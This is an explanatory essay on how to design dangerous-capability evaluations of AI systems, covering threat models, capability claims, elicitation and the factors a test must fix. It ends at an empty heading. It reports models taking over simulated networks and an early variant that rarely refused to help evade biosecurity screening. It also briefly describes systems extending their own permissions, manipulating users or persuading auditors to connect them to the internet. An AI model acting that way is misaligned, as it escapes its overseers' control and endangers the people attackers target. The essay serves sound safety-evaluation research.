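# Which factors a dangerous-capability evaluation must include beyond the target capability

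## What a dangerous-capability evaluation consists of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something severely harmful or help a person do it. The usual subjects are biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI research that a system carries out by itself. Developers test their own models, mostly before release. Outside bodies also test them, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

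The results inform decisions about release and precautions. Several large developers have published frameworks naming capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. These safeguards are refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger precautions, and evaluators try to establish whether a system has reached it.

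OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI had not yet made a final classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It took this precaution because it could not rule the capability out, which is a much lower bar than proving that the model has it.

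Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres outlined the field in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). A few such tests already existed. The Alignment Research Center, for example, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread by themselves. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities and asked developers to let test results govern training, release and security. As a rule of thumb, it suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models in five risk areas in 2024.

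### From threat model to decision

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause what harm, how, and with what resources. For example, the threat might be a small criminal group that extorts money from companies by seizing their networks. The group can pay for an AI subscription, but none of its members could break into a well-run network unaided. These details affect how evaluators test the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests that a test for an attacker with basic skills might try only jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, while a test for an expert attacker could include further training of the model.

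From the threat model evaluators derive a capability claim: a statement of what a given system can do, for or with whom, under which conditions and how reliably. For the criminal group, a claim that can serve as a running example is this:

> A small criminal group can use the system to take over a specified test network, without a skilled person's help, in at least 30% of attempts.

The 30% is arbitrary, but the claim should include some success rate, because a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts poses a different problem from one that succeeds once in three.

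Nobody can responsibly test such a claim on a hospital's live network, so evaluators use a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the harmful act. In this case, the proxy task is an attack on a network built for the test. In biology, it may involve a harmless organism. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory.

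Inferring real harm from a proxy can go wrong in either direction. A proxy may leave out the hard part, and it may also remove obstacles. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a well-run laboratory trial gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, none of which a malicious novice can count on. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers measure how similar tasks are, then require a proxy to predict results on similar but distinct tasks before anyone relies on it for less similar ones. The paper's example of a passing mark is a modest one, an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results that were not used to fit it.

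Next the evaluators fix the setup (such as the model, its tools and its time limit), run the test and get a score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ties the score to the decision. Google DeepMind defines a threshold at which misuse could occur and maps it to a score on a suite of tasks. In the running example, the score is the share of attempts that end with control of the network, and the threshold score is 30%.

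If the true success rate were 30%, three independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, so three failures would be weak evidence against that rate. Nine attempts would all fail with probability 0.7⁹, or about 4%, so after nine straight failures evaluators could fairly reject the claim of a 30% success rate for the tested setup.

Developers typically want to use a low score to argue that the model lacks the capability and so needs no special precautions. Shah and colleagues call this an inability argument and acknowledge that it can fail if a criminal puts in much more effort than the testers did. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means trying to get a system to show the most it can do through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat model, and the Frontier Model Forum advises matching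 the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve.

A model can be released despite a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biology and AI self-improvement, and released the model in November 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It had held back an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage, from research through internal use to public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

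### Four types of test

The question set is the type of evaluation that takes the fewest resources. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, consists of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could interest a malicious user. Scoring is automatic, and a full round takes days at most. However, the results are only indirect evidence that a system could cause harm, because answering questions about network protocols doesn't show that it can take over a network.

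In an agent task, evaluators give the system a goal and tools, and let it work in steps until it succeeds or stops. AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a solver exploits a flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. Ghanem explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a realistic layout and defences.

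AISI's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI planted no route of attack in it. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve out of twelve is strong evidence of a high success rate under those conditions, but the conditions favoured the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start.

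Some requests have no answer key. Two good plans for the same laboratory procedure may have hardly a sentence in common, so specialists mark each answer against a rubric, a written list of what a workable plan must contain, and their marking becomes part of the test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that the order in which answers appear can bias the marks, and that an AI system used in place of a human marker may favour answers from its own model family. Experts can also lead the session themselves. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* mentions such tests, in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack.

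Trials with human users measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Since nobody can attempt the same task afresh twice, researchers usually compare a group that has AI access with one that doesn't. AISI found that non-experts with AI models were almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus than non-experts with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Such a ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline rate, because a rise from 1% to 5% would call for a different decision than a rise from 15% to 75%. Carro and colleagues exclude these studies from their definition of a capability evaluation because the studies measure the effect of AI assistance on people, but the Frontier Model Forum counts them among the most direct evidence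 of risk that developers can get.

Trials are too expensive to repeat for every model, so developers tend to begin with cheap tests. Developers can stop if benchmarks show that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe. Otherwise, they test for bottlenecks, the skills that experts think stand between an attacker and serious harm. They simulate long stretches of an attack only if no identifiable bottleneck remains. The Frontier Model Forum sets out this order but adds that developers often run the tests in parallel.

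### Capability, performance and propensity

Evaluators have to infer a system's capability, meaning what it can do under stated conditions, from its performance in a particular test. This inference is much safer when the system succeeds than when it fails. AISI stressed that its Zero Energy results show the models' minimum capabilities and not their upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it did not solve the range as AISI set it up. It might do better with a larger budget or an expert's help.

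Propensity, as distinct from capability, is a system's tendency to do something when circumstances encourage it. OpenAI measured both capability and propensity in GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it trained for security work. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target. In a companion test with a tempting but out-of-scope service, it left that service alone 99.93% of the time, and every time when it also had safety instructions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). This restraint is reassuring for a company that lets the model work unsupervised, but it offers little protection against a criminal group, whose members would tell the model that the target is in scope.

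Propensity can also distort a capability score, because a system that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that cannot do it. Developers therefore often keep versions with weakened refusals purely for testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much refusals depend on which safeguards are switched on. When asked for help in evading screening, an early variant without the outer filters rarely refused, while variants of the same underlying model with full production safeguards always did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters.

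*FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for dangerous-capability evaluations, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm. It notes that actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the deployment environment and any filtering of the output.

### What evaluators can set differently

A factor is any feature of a test, other than the capability being tested, that evaluators could set differently. The table lists ten factors and their settings in AISI's Zero Energy test, as Help Net Security and Mathur report them.

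| Factor | What can differ | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Model, and stage of its training | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Prompts | Instructions, hints, worked examples | The objective and nothing else |
| Tools | Search, code execution, specialist programs | A machine running Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing |
| Agent software | The program around the model that lets it act in steps, call tools and manage memory | AISI noted that better agent software could improve the results |
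| Computing budget | Text generation, time or money per attempt | Median use by GPT-6.2 Astra: 73.1 million tokens (fragments of text), 15.4 hours, $168 |
| Number of attempts | Runs per system | 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra; 11 complete runs for GPT-6 Astra |
| Human help | None, a novice, an expert | None |
| Network access | Internet connection, starting position | Internet off; more internal access than AISI intended |
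| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters, monitoring | Off |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and who judges | Recovery of the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password |

Several of these settings also determine the system under test, which is what evaluators attribute the result to. It may be the bare model, the model with its tools, or the full product with its safeguards. With safeguards off, the result of Zero Energy applies to the model with its tools, and is little evidence of what the criminal group could do with the public product.

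Carro and colleagues group tools, budget and access method under "background conditions". Two further terms, neither standard in the field, distinguish the ways these conditions matter. A defining factor is one whose setting is part of the capability claim, so changing it changes the question being tested. The absence of skilled help is a defining factor in the criminal-group claim, because a run in which a professional intruder steers the system would test a different question. A causal factor changes the probability of success, whether or not it is part of the claim. The computing budget is a causal factor if more hours or tokens would let the system take over the network more often, even though neither is part of the claim.

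## Conceptual analysis: factors fixed by the capability claim

To decide whether a test condition is a defining factor, evaluators have to know what the capability claim means, and the hardest word to interpret is "can". A model might fail to take over a network with one set of tools and succeed with another, so evaluators need a rule for which setup counts before they can say whether the model has the capability.

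The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose such a rule in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They adapt a long philosophical debate about human abilities to language models.

### When a model can do something

To test an ability, an evaluator must first choose a set of tasks and a success condition for each. The crudest test would give the model one task under one set of conditions and infer its ability from the result.

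Harding and Sharadin improve on this crude test with the example of Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He could judge a single vase correctly by luck, so they require reliable success over many vases. He could also have the skill but fail in bad light, so failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that he lacks it. These two changes lead to what they call the orthodox analysis, on which a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably does X. They take this to be the working assumption of machine-learning practitioners.

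The orthodox analysis still lets coincidences through. Kevin might have memorised which of these particular vases are forgeries. Similarly, a language model with an instruction to answer "57" to every question will get 23 + 34 right without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about what the output is directed at. Slightly simplified, their analysis is:

A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X.

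They call this "trying" for short, without assuming that a model has intentions. An output can be directed at X and still be wrong, as when a model does a sum and makes a mistake.

They suggest changing the input to find out whether an output is directed at X. A relevant change should alter the output, and an irrelevant one should not. For example, a model that is adding will give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, but the same answer if "plus" replaces the sign. The model instructed to answer "57" fails the first check because its answer stays the same when the number changes.

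The evaluation procedure follows from the definition. Evaluators run many tasks under several sets of conditions and discard every output that fails the check. If the remaining outputs succeed reliably under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability. Evaluators discard refusals rather than count them as failures, because a refusal isn't an attempt at the task. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming much about a model that tries on only a narrow range of tasks.

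The check suits short answers better than long attacks. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may type different commands on each run even if nothing about the network has changed. Evaluators would have to compare an agent's strategies or results instead of its exact output. Harding and Sharadin don't insist on the check, and they accept that evaluators may sometimes have to study the computation inside a model to find out what it is doing.

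### Where the model ends

At its core, a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this function. They treat everything that turns the function into a usable program as a background condition: the prompt, the sampling procedure that uses the scores to pick a token, the agent software, the content filters, and any outside program that runs code written by the model. They point out that researchers vary these conditions between evaluations and see performance change while the function stays the same. Worked examples in the prompt often improve performance, and a different sampling procedure can too.

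They also offer a general rule, the "fixed point" perspective, under which a feature counts as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations. They add that agent software can become so complex that it makes sense to call the combination of model and software a new model. Further training always produces a new model, because it changes the function itself. However, if a model needs very little further training to succeed at a task, they count this as indirect evidence that it already had the ability.

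Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary is largely a convention, and their rule can place it differently for different evaluators. A developer who can switch off the content filter will treat it as a background condition. An outside tester who can only test the product with the filter on could, by the same rule, count the filter as part of the model. Two results about "the model" may therefore concern different systems.

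In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, attribute capabilities to a broader unit, the "AI system", which includes the model, its standing prompts and any database it draws on. In one of their examples, a model has no skill in cyberattacks, but its standing prompt contains the documentation for attack software. The system may have the skill, because the model can learn from the documentation as it reads. Harding and Sharadin would more naturally call the prompt a condition that brings out an ability of the model. Evaluators can use either description, as long as they attribute the result to the same thing that the capability claim is about.

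The difference between generic and deployment-specific abilities matters most for safeguards. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output. On their view, the model keeps its generic ability, because it would still succeed under some conditions, but it lacks the ability specific to its deployment, where the filter is always on. The filter masks the generic ability, much as bubble wrap around a vase masks your ability to break it. To test a deployment-specific ability, evaluators hold fixed whatever the user cannot change and vary the rest. For a chatbot on a website, they can usually vary only the prompt.

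Developers may want to deny either kind of ability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish an inability argument, that the system cannot do X "even absent any safeguards", from a control argument, that it cannot do X given the existing safeguards. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a developer who makes an inability argument denies the generic ability, while one who makes a control argument denies only the deployment-specific ability. If someone steals the model or gets round the filter, the control argument fails, but a sound inability argument would still hold.

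Refusal training is harder to classify than a filter, because it changes the model. Harding and Sharadin think that this training mostly leaves harmful abilities in place and makes the model less likely to try. They regard perfect refusal training as hypothetical for now, but if no prompt could ever get the model to try, most people would say that the ability was gone. The definition might still count the model as having it, because the model would succeed if it tried. They mention a fix from the literature on human abilities, which requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to X. For a language model, they measure availability by how probable the action is.

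### Prompts and tools that contain the solution

The phrase "some set of background conditions" is very permissive. Harding and Sharadin even recommend that researchers who compare models find the most favourable conditions for each one instead of giving them all the same prompt. An evaluator could abuse this freedom by writing the solution into the prompt, so that the model "succeeds" by repeating it.

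The directedness condition excludes success that comes only from copying. Suppose the prompt lists the exact commands for taking over the test network. The evaluator changes the network's passwords and addresses but leaves the list unchanged. A model that was only copying will type the old commands and fail, so its earlier success doesn't count. The same method exposes a model that memorised the solution during training, although Harding and Sharadin concede that such tests take careful work if the training data is secret.

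However, the condition still allows some kinds of excessive help. Suppose the evaluator gives the model a program that can take over any network of this type by itself. The model only has to type the program's name and the network's address. The command changes if the address changes and stays the same if the evaluator rewords the request, so the output passes both checks. The best explanation of the output is also that it is directed at taking over the network. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model can therefore take over networks, even though the program carries out nearly every step.

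An expert's written method raises the same problem if it is general enough for the model to apply to an unfamiliar network. The directedness condition distinguishes doing the task from doing something that happens to look like it, but it doesn't limit how much of the task someone may do for the model in advance.

Whether the program belongs in the test depends on who could get it. If anyone can download it, the criminal group can too, and a test without it would underestimate what the group could do. With the program, the group might even manage without AI, which evaluators would discover only from a comparison run without AI. If the evaluators spent six months writing the program and nobody else has a copy, a run with it tests a different claim. Evaluators need the threat model to tell which case applies, because the AI model's outputs won't reveal it.

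Evaluators therefore need to restrict the definition before using it for dangerous capabilities, so that "some set of background conditions" means some set that the actor in the threat model could bring about.

### How a threat model narrows the conditions

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the security-evaluation firm Pattern Labs, bases an evaluation's design on the decision it will inform. Evaluators first ask who will use the result and for what, then specify the threat, derive the capabilities that would make a critical difference to it, and set a threshold, with each step narrowing the options for the next.

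The running example is a decision-maker who must allow or forbid the deployment of an AI system that software developers with no security training might use to attack critical infrastructure. The decision-maker cares only about the coming year, a single jurisdiction, and insiders, meaning developers who already work at the facilities. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluation doesn't need to test attacks on them.

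The restriction to insiders changes the test considerably. An outside attacker has to research the target first (external reconnaissance). An insider already has some knowledge of the target and would probably act from within its network, so Gekker and colleagues drop reconnaissance from their critical capabilities. They also drop general programming skill, since the developers already have it. They keep lateral movement, which means moving from one machine on a network to more important ones. Their suggested threshold is code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. Evaluators can test the code against the security products that such facilities must have.

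For this claim, evaluators should start the system inside the network and may describe the layout in the prompt. The same two settings would give the criminal group an unrealistic advantage, because it starts outside the network and doesn't know the layout. Starting position is a defining factor in both cases, but it differs between the two threat models.

A threat model can also help evaluators decide whether to allow internet access, which Gekker and colleagues present as a dilemma. A system with web access can look up a known flaw, so the test no longer shows whether it could find a new one. Without web access, the test is unrealistic because real attackers are online. The dilemma is sharpest for a claim about discovering flaws. The criminal-group claim is about taking over a network, and the harm to the victim is the same whether the attackers found the flaw themselves or read about it,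 so that test should include internet access. Evaluators may still have to switch it off for safety, in which case the result understates what the group could do.

A time limit can be a defining factor or a causal one, depending on its purpose. Gekker and colleagues note that evaluators may impose one to make a task harder or to imitate a constraint that real attackers would face. A limit that only adjusts the difficulty is a causal factor. But if the insider has one night before the next security check, the limit is part of the capability claim, and evaluators who extend it are testing a different claim.

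Even the scoring rule can follow from the threat. Gekker and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that scores each task in two ways. It marks the whole task pass or fail, which suits the worry that a system will act alone, and it averages scores over sub-tasks, which suits the worry that the system will help a human attacker who may need help with only one stage.

### The criminal-group claim, word by word

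Goemans and colleagues build each of their risk models from a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. In their example, an AI system helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The criminal-group claim has these elements too, and adds limits on help and a success rate. Its wording still leaves a good deal open:

| Words | What they fix | What they leave open |
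|---|---|---|
| "A small criminal group" | The actor: people who could not break into a well-run network unaided | How many people, with how much money and time |
| "can use the system … without a skilled person's help" | The permitted help: the group may steer the system, but no expert may | Whether "the system" is the public product or the bare model, and which other software the group may add |
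| "a specified test network" | The target | Whether the group starts with any access, and whether anyone is defending the network |
| "take over" | Success: control of the network, which is more than access to one machine | Which accounts count as control, and whether an attack that the victim notices still counts |
| "in at least 30% of attempts" | Reliability | How long an attempt lasts, and whether a refusal counts as a failed attempt |

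The most serious gap in the capability claim is that it doesn't define "the system". If the term means the public product, the safeguards are a defining factor and evaluators should leave them on, but if it means the bare model, evaluators should switch them off.

It also matters that the subject of the claim is the group. Harding and Sharadin analyse only claims of the form "the model can do X" and set aside claims about what people can do with a model. They note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create it by itself. A test in which the system works alone is therefore only partial evidence about the group. If the system succeeds, that is evidence that the group can too, since the group would only have to start the same system in the same setup. But if it fails, the group might still have been able to help it past the point where it got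 stuck.

How evaluators count refusals can change the answer. Suppose that the group makes ten attempts, the product refuses eight times, and one of the other two attempts succeeds. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards the refusals and gives a success rate of 50%, based on only two attempts. If every attempt counts, the rate is 10%, well below the 30% in the claim. The 50% rate is closer to what the group could achieve if it found a way around the refusals, and the 10% rate is closer to what it would achieve if it didn't. Harding and Sharadin advise reporting how often a model tries if the evaluation is meant to show what the model will do in practice.

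A fuller version of the claim would close most of these gaps:

> Three people with ordinary computing skills, using the public product and any free software they can find, can gain administrative control of the test network from outside in at least 30% of attempts. Each attempt is limited to two weeks and $5,000. The network has automated defences but no security team, and refusals count as failures.

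The numbers are invented. In the short version, the computing budget was only a causal factor. Here it is also a defining factor because the claim specifies $5,000 and two weeks, so evaluators who spend $50,000 on an attempt are testing a different group.

However, a more detailed claim covers fewer situations. Evaluators can infer little about five people with $20,000 from a claim about three people with $5,000. If they wrote every setting of their test into the claim, down to the version of the operating system, the test would match the claim perfectly but provide no information about a real attack. A setting belongs in the claim if the threat model gives a reason for it, as it does for the group's lack of expertise. The claim should not fix the wording of the prompt, because the group can try as many wordings as it likes.

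### How much elicitation the actor requires

When a claim leaves a setting open, evaluators have to look for the best value the actor could find. They can't observe the actor, so they need a substitute. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this substitute a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as the actor. If the team can't get a model to do the dangerous task, the actor presumably can't either.

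Evaluators can judge whether the elicitation was good enough by comparing the testers' labour and skills with the attackers'. In Redwood Research's example, the testers are 100 full-time contractors and the attackers are terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists combined, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. For the criminal group, a handful of professional penetration testers, who break into networks with the owners' permission, might be enough. A foreign intelligence service would require far more.

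Using professionals departs from the claim, which excludes skilled help, but this weakens the evidence only if they succeed. Their own expertise may then be the reason, and evaluators would have to repeat the test with less skilled people or with no human help. If the professionals fail, the less skilled group would almost certainly fail too, so the test is good evidence against the claim. Evaluators can therefore deliberately set a defining factor more generously than the claim allows when they want to rule a capability out.

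Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish only lower bounds on a system's capabilities. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they found the best method of eliciting a capability, so better agent software or further training might turn a failure into a success. In a case they cite, new agent software raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one type of software flaw from 5% to 71%. Sharkey and colleagues likewise hold that behavioural tests cannot conclusively show that a system lacks a capability.

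This objection refutes the claim that a system could not do X under any conditions, but the conclusion of an inability argument is often weaker. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), such an argument has to show that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any setting it could realistically be in, including unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. Testers support the argument by training the system further on the proxy tasks and showing that it still fails. A denial of the criminal-group claim is narrower still, because it covers only what one kind of attacker could do with one system.

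Barnett and Thiergart accept that misuse is different because testers don't need to find a system's true limit. They only need to be better than the attackers at eliciting its capabilities. Their paper *Declare and Justify* (2024) suggests that testers could have an advantage because they work with models that have no safety training and train them further, while the public gets only monitored access. But they thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time were missing important threats or eliciting too little. They also doubted that testers could match a state, whose abilities are secret and hard to estimate.

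Redwood Research's second reply is that somewhat incomplete elicitation is acceptable if the developer leaves a safety margin by acting well before the dangerous level. In the running example, a developer could require stronger precautions at a 10% success rate instead of 30%, which would cover attackers who do up to three times as well as the testers. That margin would have been far too small for the fourteenfold gain in the GPT-4 Turbo result. To set an adequate margin, the developer needs a good estimate of how much the testers missed.

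The stronger reply seems to be that only the evaluators have special access to the model, because the developer controls who gets it. But if the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) become public, attackers can also train the model further and remove its refusals, as the evaluators did. Barnett and Thiergart note that theft has the same effect, so any safety argument that relies on the evaluators' special access also relies on the developer's security.

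Open release also removes any limit on how long others can work on the model. Agent software and training methods keep improving, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". While the weights are secure, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results get worse. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so Goemans and colleagues expect the safety case for an open model to need more foresight.

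For an openly released model, the permitted conditions in the claim should include further training, the removal of refusals, and any agent software people write later. A test can cover the first two, but the third requires a forecast, which a developer implicitly makes when it publishes weights based on today's test results.

### Tools that a system could acquire for itself

Besides the tools people supply, a system with internet access may obtain others itself by downloading software, opening accounts or persuading someone to give it a password. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, and they define its capabilities relative to its affordances.

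A system's absolute capabilities are what it could do given any affordances at all, while its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A model in cold storage, not loaded onto any computer, has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but not the contextual capability. Reachable capabilities lie in between and include what the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its current situation. For example, a system that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator online, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability.

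Absolute capabilities correspond roughly to Harding and Sharadin's generic abilities, and contextual capabilities to their deployment-specific abilities. Reachable capabilities have no counterpart in their analysis, where the evaluator sets the background conditions and the model doesn't alter them.

Some affordances let a system gain many others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that can create cloud accounts and manage login credentials, and can then allocate computing resources to itself or extend its own permissions. The *Playbook* also raises the possibility that an advanced system might manipulate badly informed users into giving it further affordances. Sharkey and colleagues raise the same concern about testing, where a sufficiently capable system with only a text terminal might persuade its auditors to connect it to the internet.

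It seems best for the capability claim to include what the system starts with and what it may spend, but not the tools it obtains along the way. If the criminal group's system downloads a scanning program or rents a server with the group's money, it does so as part of the attack. Listing the permitted programs in the claim would exclude an attack that the group could carry out. The claim still needs some limits, because without them it would cover a system that starts with a million dollars, which this group doesn't have.

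Evaluators often install the tools in advance, as AISI did with Kali Linux in its Zero Energy test. This saves time and does little harm if any attacker could install the same tools in an hour. It matters more if the tool is hard to get. Suppose a system takes over the network in 60% of runs when it has a stolen password and never without one, and it obtains a password in half of its attempts. If its chance of success doesn't depend on how it got the password, its overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. A test that supplies the password would give a rate of 60%, twice the overall rate, and a test in which the system can't obtain one would give a rate of zero.

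Evaluators can therefore save effort by supplying the tool in the first test. They need to test whether the system can obtain the tool only if it succeeds in that test.

Reachable capabilities matter most when the threat is a system that acts against its developer's wishes. No human attacker's budget or skill then limits the conditions the evaluation must cover, and Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators would have to get close to the system's true limit. They see no way at present to justify assuming that evaluators have done so. Evaluators can still fix which accounts the system starts with, which networks it can reach and which actions need a person's approval. A claim about a system confined to a company's internal servers is narrower than one about the same system on the open internet, and a developer can enforce that confinement.

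Such a claim holds only while the starting conditions stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances, for example by adding a plug-in, loosening a filter or releasing the system to more people. Even if the model is unchanged, the earlier test no longer covers what the system can reach.

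## Causal analysis: factors that change the result

A capability claim leaves many evaluation settings unspecified. The claim about criminal groups doesn't include the prompt wording or the agent software, yet either could determine whether an attack succeeds. To choose these settings well, evaluators need to know which factors change the probability of success, and by how much.

### Capability as a disposition

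*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) treats a capability as a disposition, a stable property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if struck hard enough. Similarly, a system can be capable of taking over networks without ever having done so.

They express a disposition as a conditional probability:

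p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as taking over the test network, π is the context, meaning the features of the situation that might affect the behaviour, and θ is the properties of the system itself. To measure the disposition, evaluators hold the system fixed, change the context and record how the probability of the behaviour changes. They don't need to know how the system works inside, just as someone can measure how much force breaks a glass without knowing why glass is brittle.

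Harding and Sharadin ask whether a model reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, which has a yes-or-no answer. Voudouris and colleagues want to know how the model's success rate changes with the conditions. Suppose a system takes over the network in 60% of attempts on a $5,000 budget and in 5% on a $500 budget. Both numbers describe its capability, and which one matters depends on how much the attacker can spend.

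The method has four steps. Evaluators first specify the system. They then form a hypothesis about which features of the context affect the behaviour, and find a way to measure those features before testing the system. Finally, they vary the features, repeat each test often enough to average out chance, and estimate the probability of the behaviour at each setting.

In an arithmetic example, Voudouris and colleagues hypothesise that a model's success at a long calculation depends on the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. Evaluators can count all three before testing a model. They could then use the results to find, for example, the largest number of steps at which the model still succeeds reliably. Measuring the features in advance prevents circular reasoning. If evaluators call a problem hard because the model failed it, they can't use its difficulty to explain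 the failure.

For cyberattacks, the paper suggests that the relevant features might include the complexity of the exploit chain, the novelty of the flaws and the specialist knowledge required. To test the criminal-group claim more broadly, evaluators could build networks that require two, four or eight successive exploits and see where the success rate falls below 30%.

### Task demands and incentives

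Voudouris and colleagues distinguish task demands, which make a behaviour easier or harder, from incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to attempt it. Capabilities vary with demands, and propensities with incentives. The length of an exploit chain is a demand. Incentives include how malicious the user seems and whether the prompt contains hints that someone is monitoring the session.

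Causal analysis helps evaluators interpret a failure. If the success rate rises when they simplify the network, the original task was probably too hard for the system. If it rises when the user claims to be an authorised tester, the system was probably declining to try.

Capabilities and propensities can also affect success in different ways. More capability normally helps, but too much of a propensity can do as much damage as too little. An overcautious system might scan a network for days without trying an exploit, while a reckless one would set off every alarm. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model this with a product of two S-shaped curves:

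P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

In this formula, θ is the strength of the propensity, and b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1, the parameter a sets how sharply success changes at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. Without an upper limit, the last term drops out and the formula becomes a standard model of capability.

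Researchers prompted six families of models towards or away from tendencies such as risk aversion. Estimates of capability and propensity together predicted the models' results better than either did alone. However, the propensity estimates came from deliberately easy multiple-choice questions, which are very different from carrying out a cyberattack. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that a propensity can predict results in one situation and be irrelevant in another. It proposes a generic set of propensities so that evaluators don't have to invent a new list for each problem.

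Some features of the context are neither clearly demands nor clearly incentives. Voudouris and colleagues mention deliberation time and the availability of tools, and evaluators have to set both when they test the criminal-group claim.

### What a single score leaves out

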